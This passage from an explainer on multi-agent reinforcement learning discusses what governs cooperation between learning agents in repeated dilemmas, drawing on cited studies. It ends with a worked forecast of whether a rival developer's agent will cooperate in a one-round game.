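Cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 with the unforgiving partner and 2/3 with the copying one. Between those values, the agent should always cooperate with the unforgiving partner but does better by alternating with the copying one. Raising the discount factor from 0.4 to 0.6 can therefore turn defection into cooperation with the unforgiving partner, without changing the payoffs or the learning algorithm. Agents also can't reciprocate if they can't remember what happened. Garrido-Merchán concludes that cooperation rates in repeated dilemmas measure settings like these at least as much as they measure the algorithm.

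### What else a forecaster needs to know

Agents' starting behaviour affected the results in both Commons Harvest and Externality Mushrooms, so anyone predicting cooperation should consider what the agents learned before they met. Agents from different developers will probably have different histories, and a group that has already settled into defection may need more sharing than a new one.

Cooperation also depends on the agents' learning method and its settings, which a developer rarely knows for a rival's agent. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) kept the payoffs and discount factor fixed and found that more runs ended in cooperation when agents updated their estimates slowly and rarely tried random actions. *Learned Collusion* (2023) found that more experimentation made cooperation less stable but also helped agents escape from long periods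 of mutual defection.

Agents that can recognise a partner, or at least see its record, have different incentives from agents that meet strangers. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents choose partners based on their past actions. Defecting still earns more in the current round, but it may drive away future partners. If agents are anonymous, a defector can start again with someone who knows nothing about it. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) analyses repeated games with this kind of anonymity and searches for the best equilibrium instead of only determining which ones exist.

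The hardest thing to learn may be how much weight another developer's agent gives to its own reward. A rival developer has no obligation to disclose that number, and a language model that follows a prompt may not have one.

### A forecast for two rival agents

Suppose developer A knows from testing that its agent will cooperate. The agent is about to play one round of the two-choice game against developer B's agent, and A wants to know whether its agent's principal will gain. If B's agent gives weight *s* to its own reward and 1 − *s* to that of A's agent, it has an incentive to cooperate when *s* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*).

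A doesn't know *s*, so it might assume that all values from 0.5 (a common reward) to 1 (pure self-interest) are equally likely. It should also allow for agents that don't follow their incentives. For illustration, suppose that B's agent cooperates 80% to 100% of the time when its incentive is to cooperate, and 0% to 50% of the time when its incentive is to defect. The 50% is a rough figure based on the team-focused agents that cooperated in at least four of the eight environments where the formula favoured defection.

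| | Cooperating costs 1 | Cooperating costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent should cooperate if *s* is below | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Chance that *s* is low enough | 67% | 25% |
| Chance that B's agent cooperates | 53% to 83% | 20% to 63% |
| Average gain for A's principal | 1.7 to 3.2 | −2.0 to 0.1 |

These ranges may be narrow enough to guide A's decision, even though they are too wide to predict what B's agent will do. At a cost of 1, A's principal gains on average if B's agent cooperates more than 20% of the time, so the encounter looks worthwhile. At a cost of 3, the threshold rises to 60%, and A should probably stay away.

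The guess about B's self-interest matters as much as the allowance for learning. If A thinks there is an even chance that B built a purely selfish agent, and otherwise keeps its original guess, the forecast at a cost of 1 falls to between 27% and 67%. The principal would still gain 0.3 to 2.3 on average. Trial rounds against B's agent would narrow the range, as long as B doesn't retrain the agent first and it behaves the same way in the real encounter.
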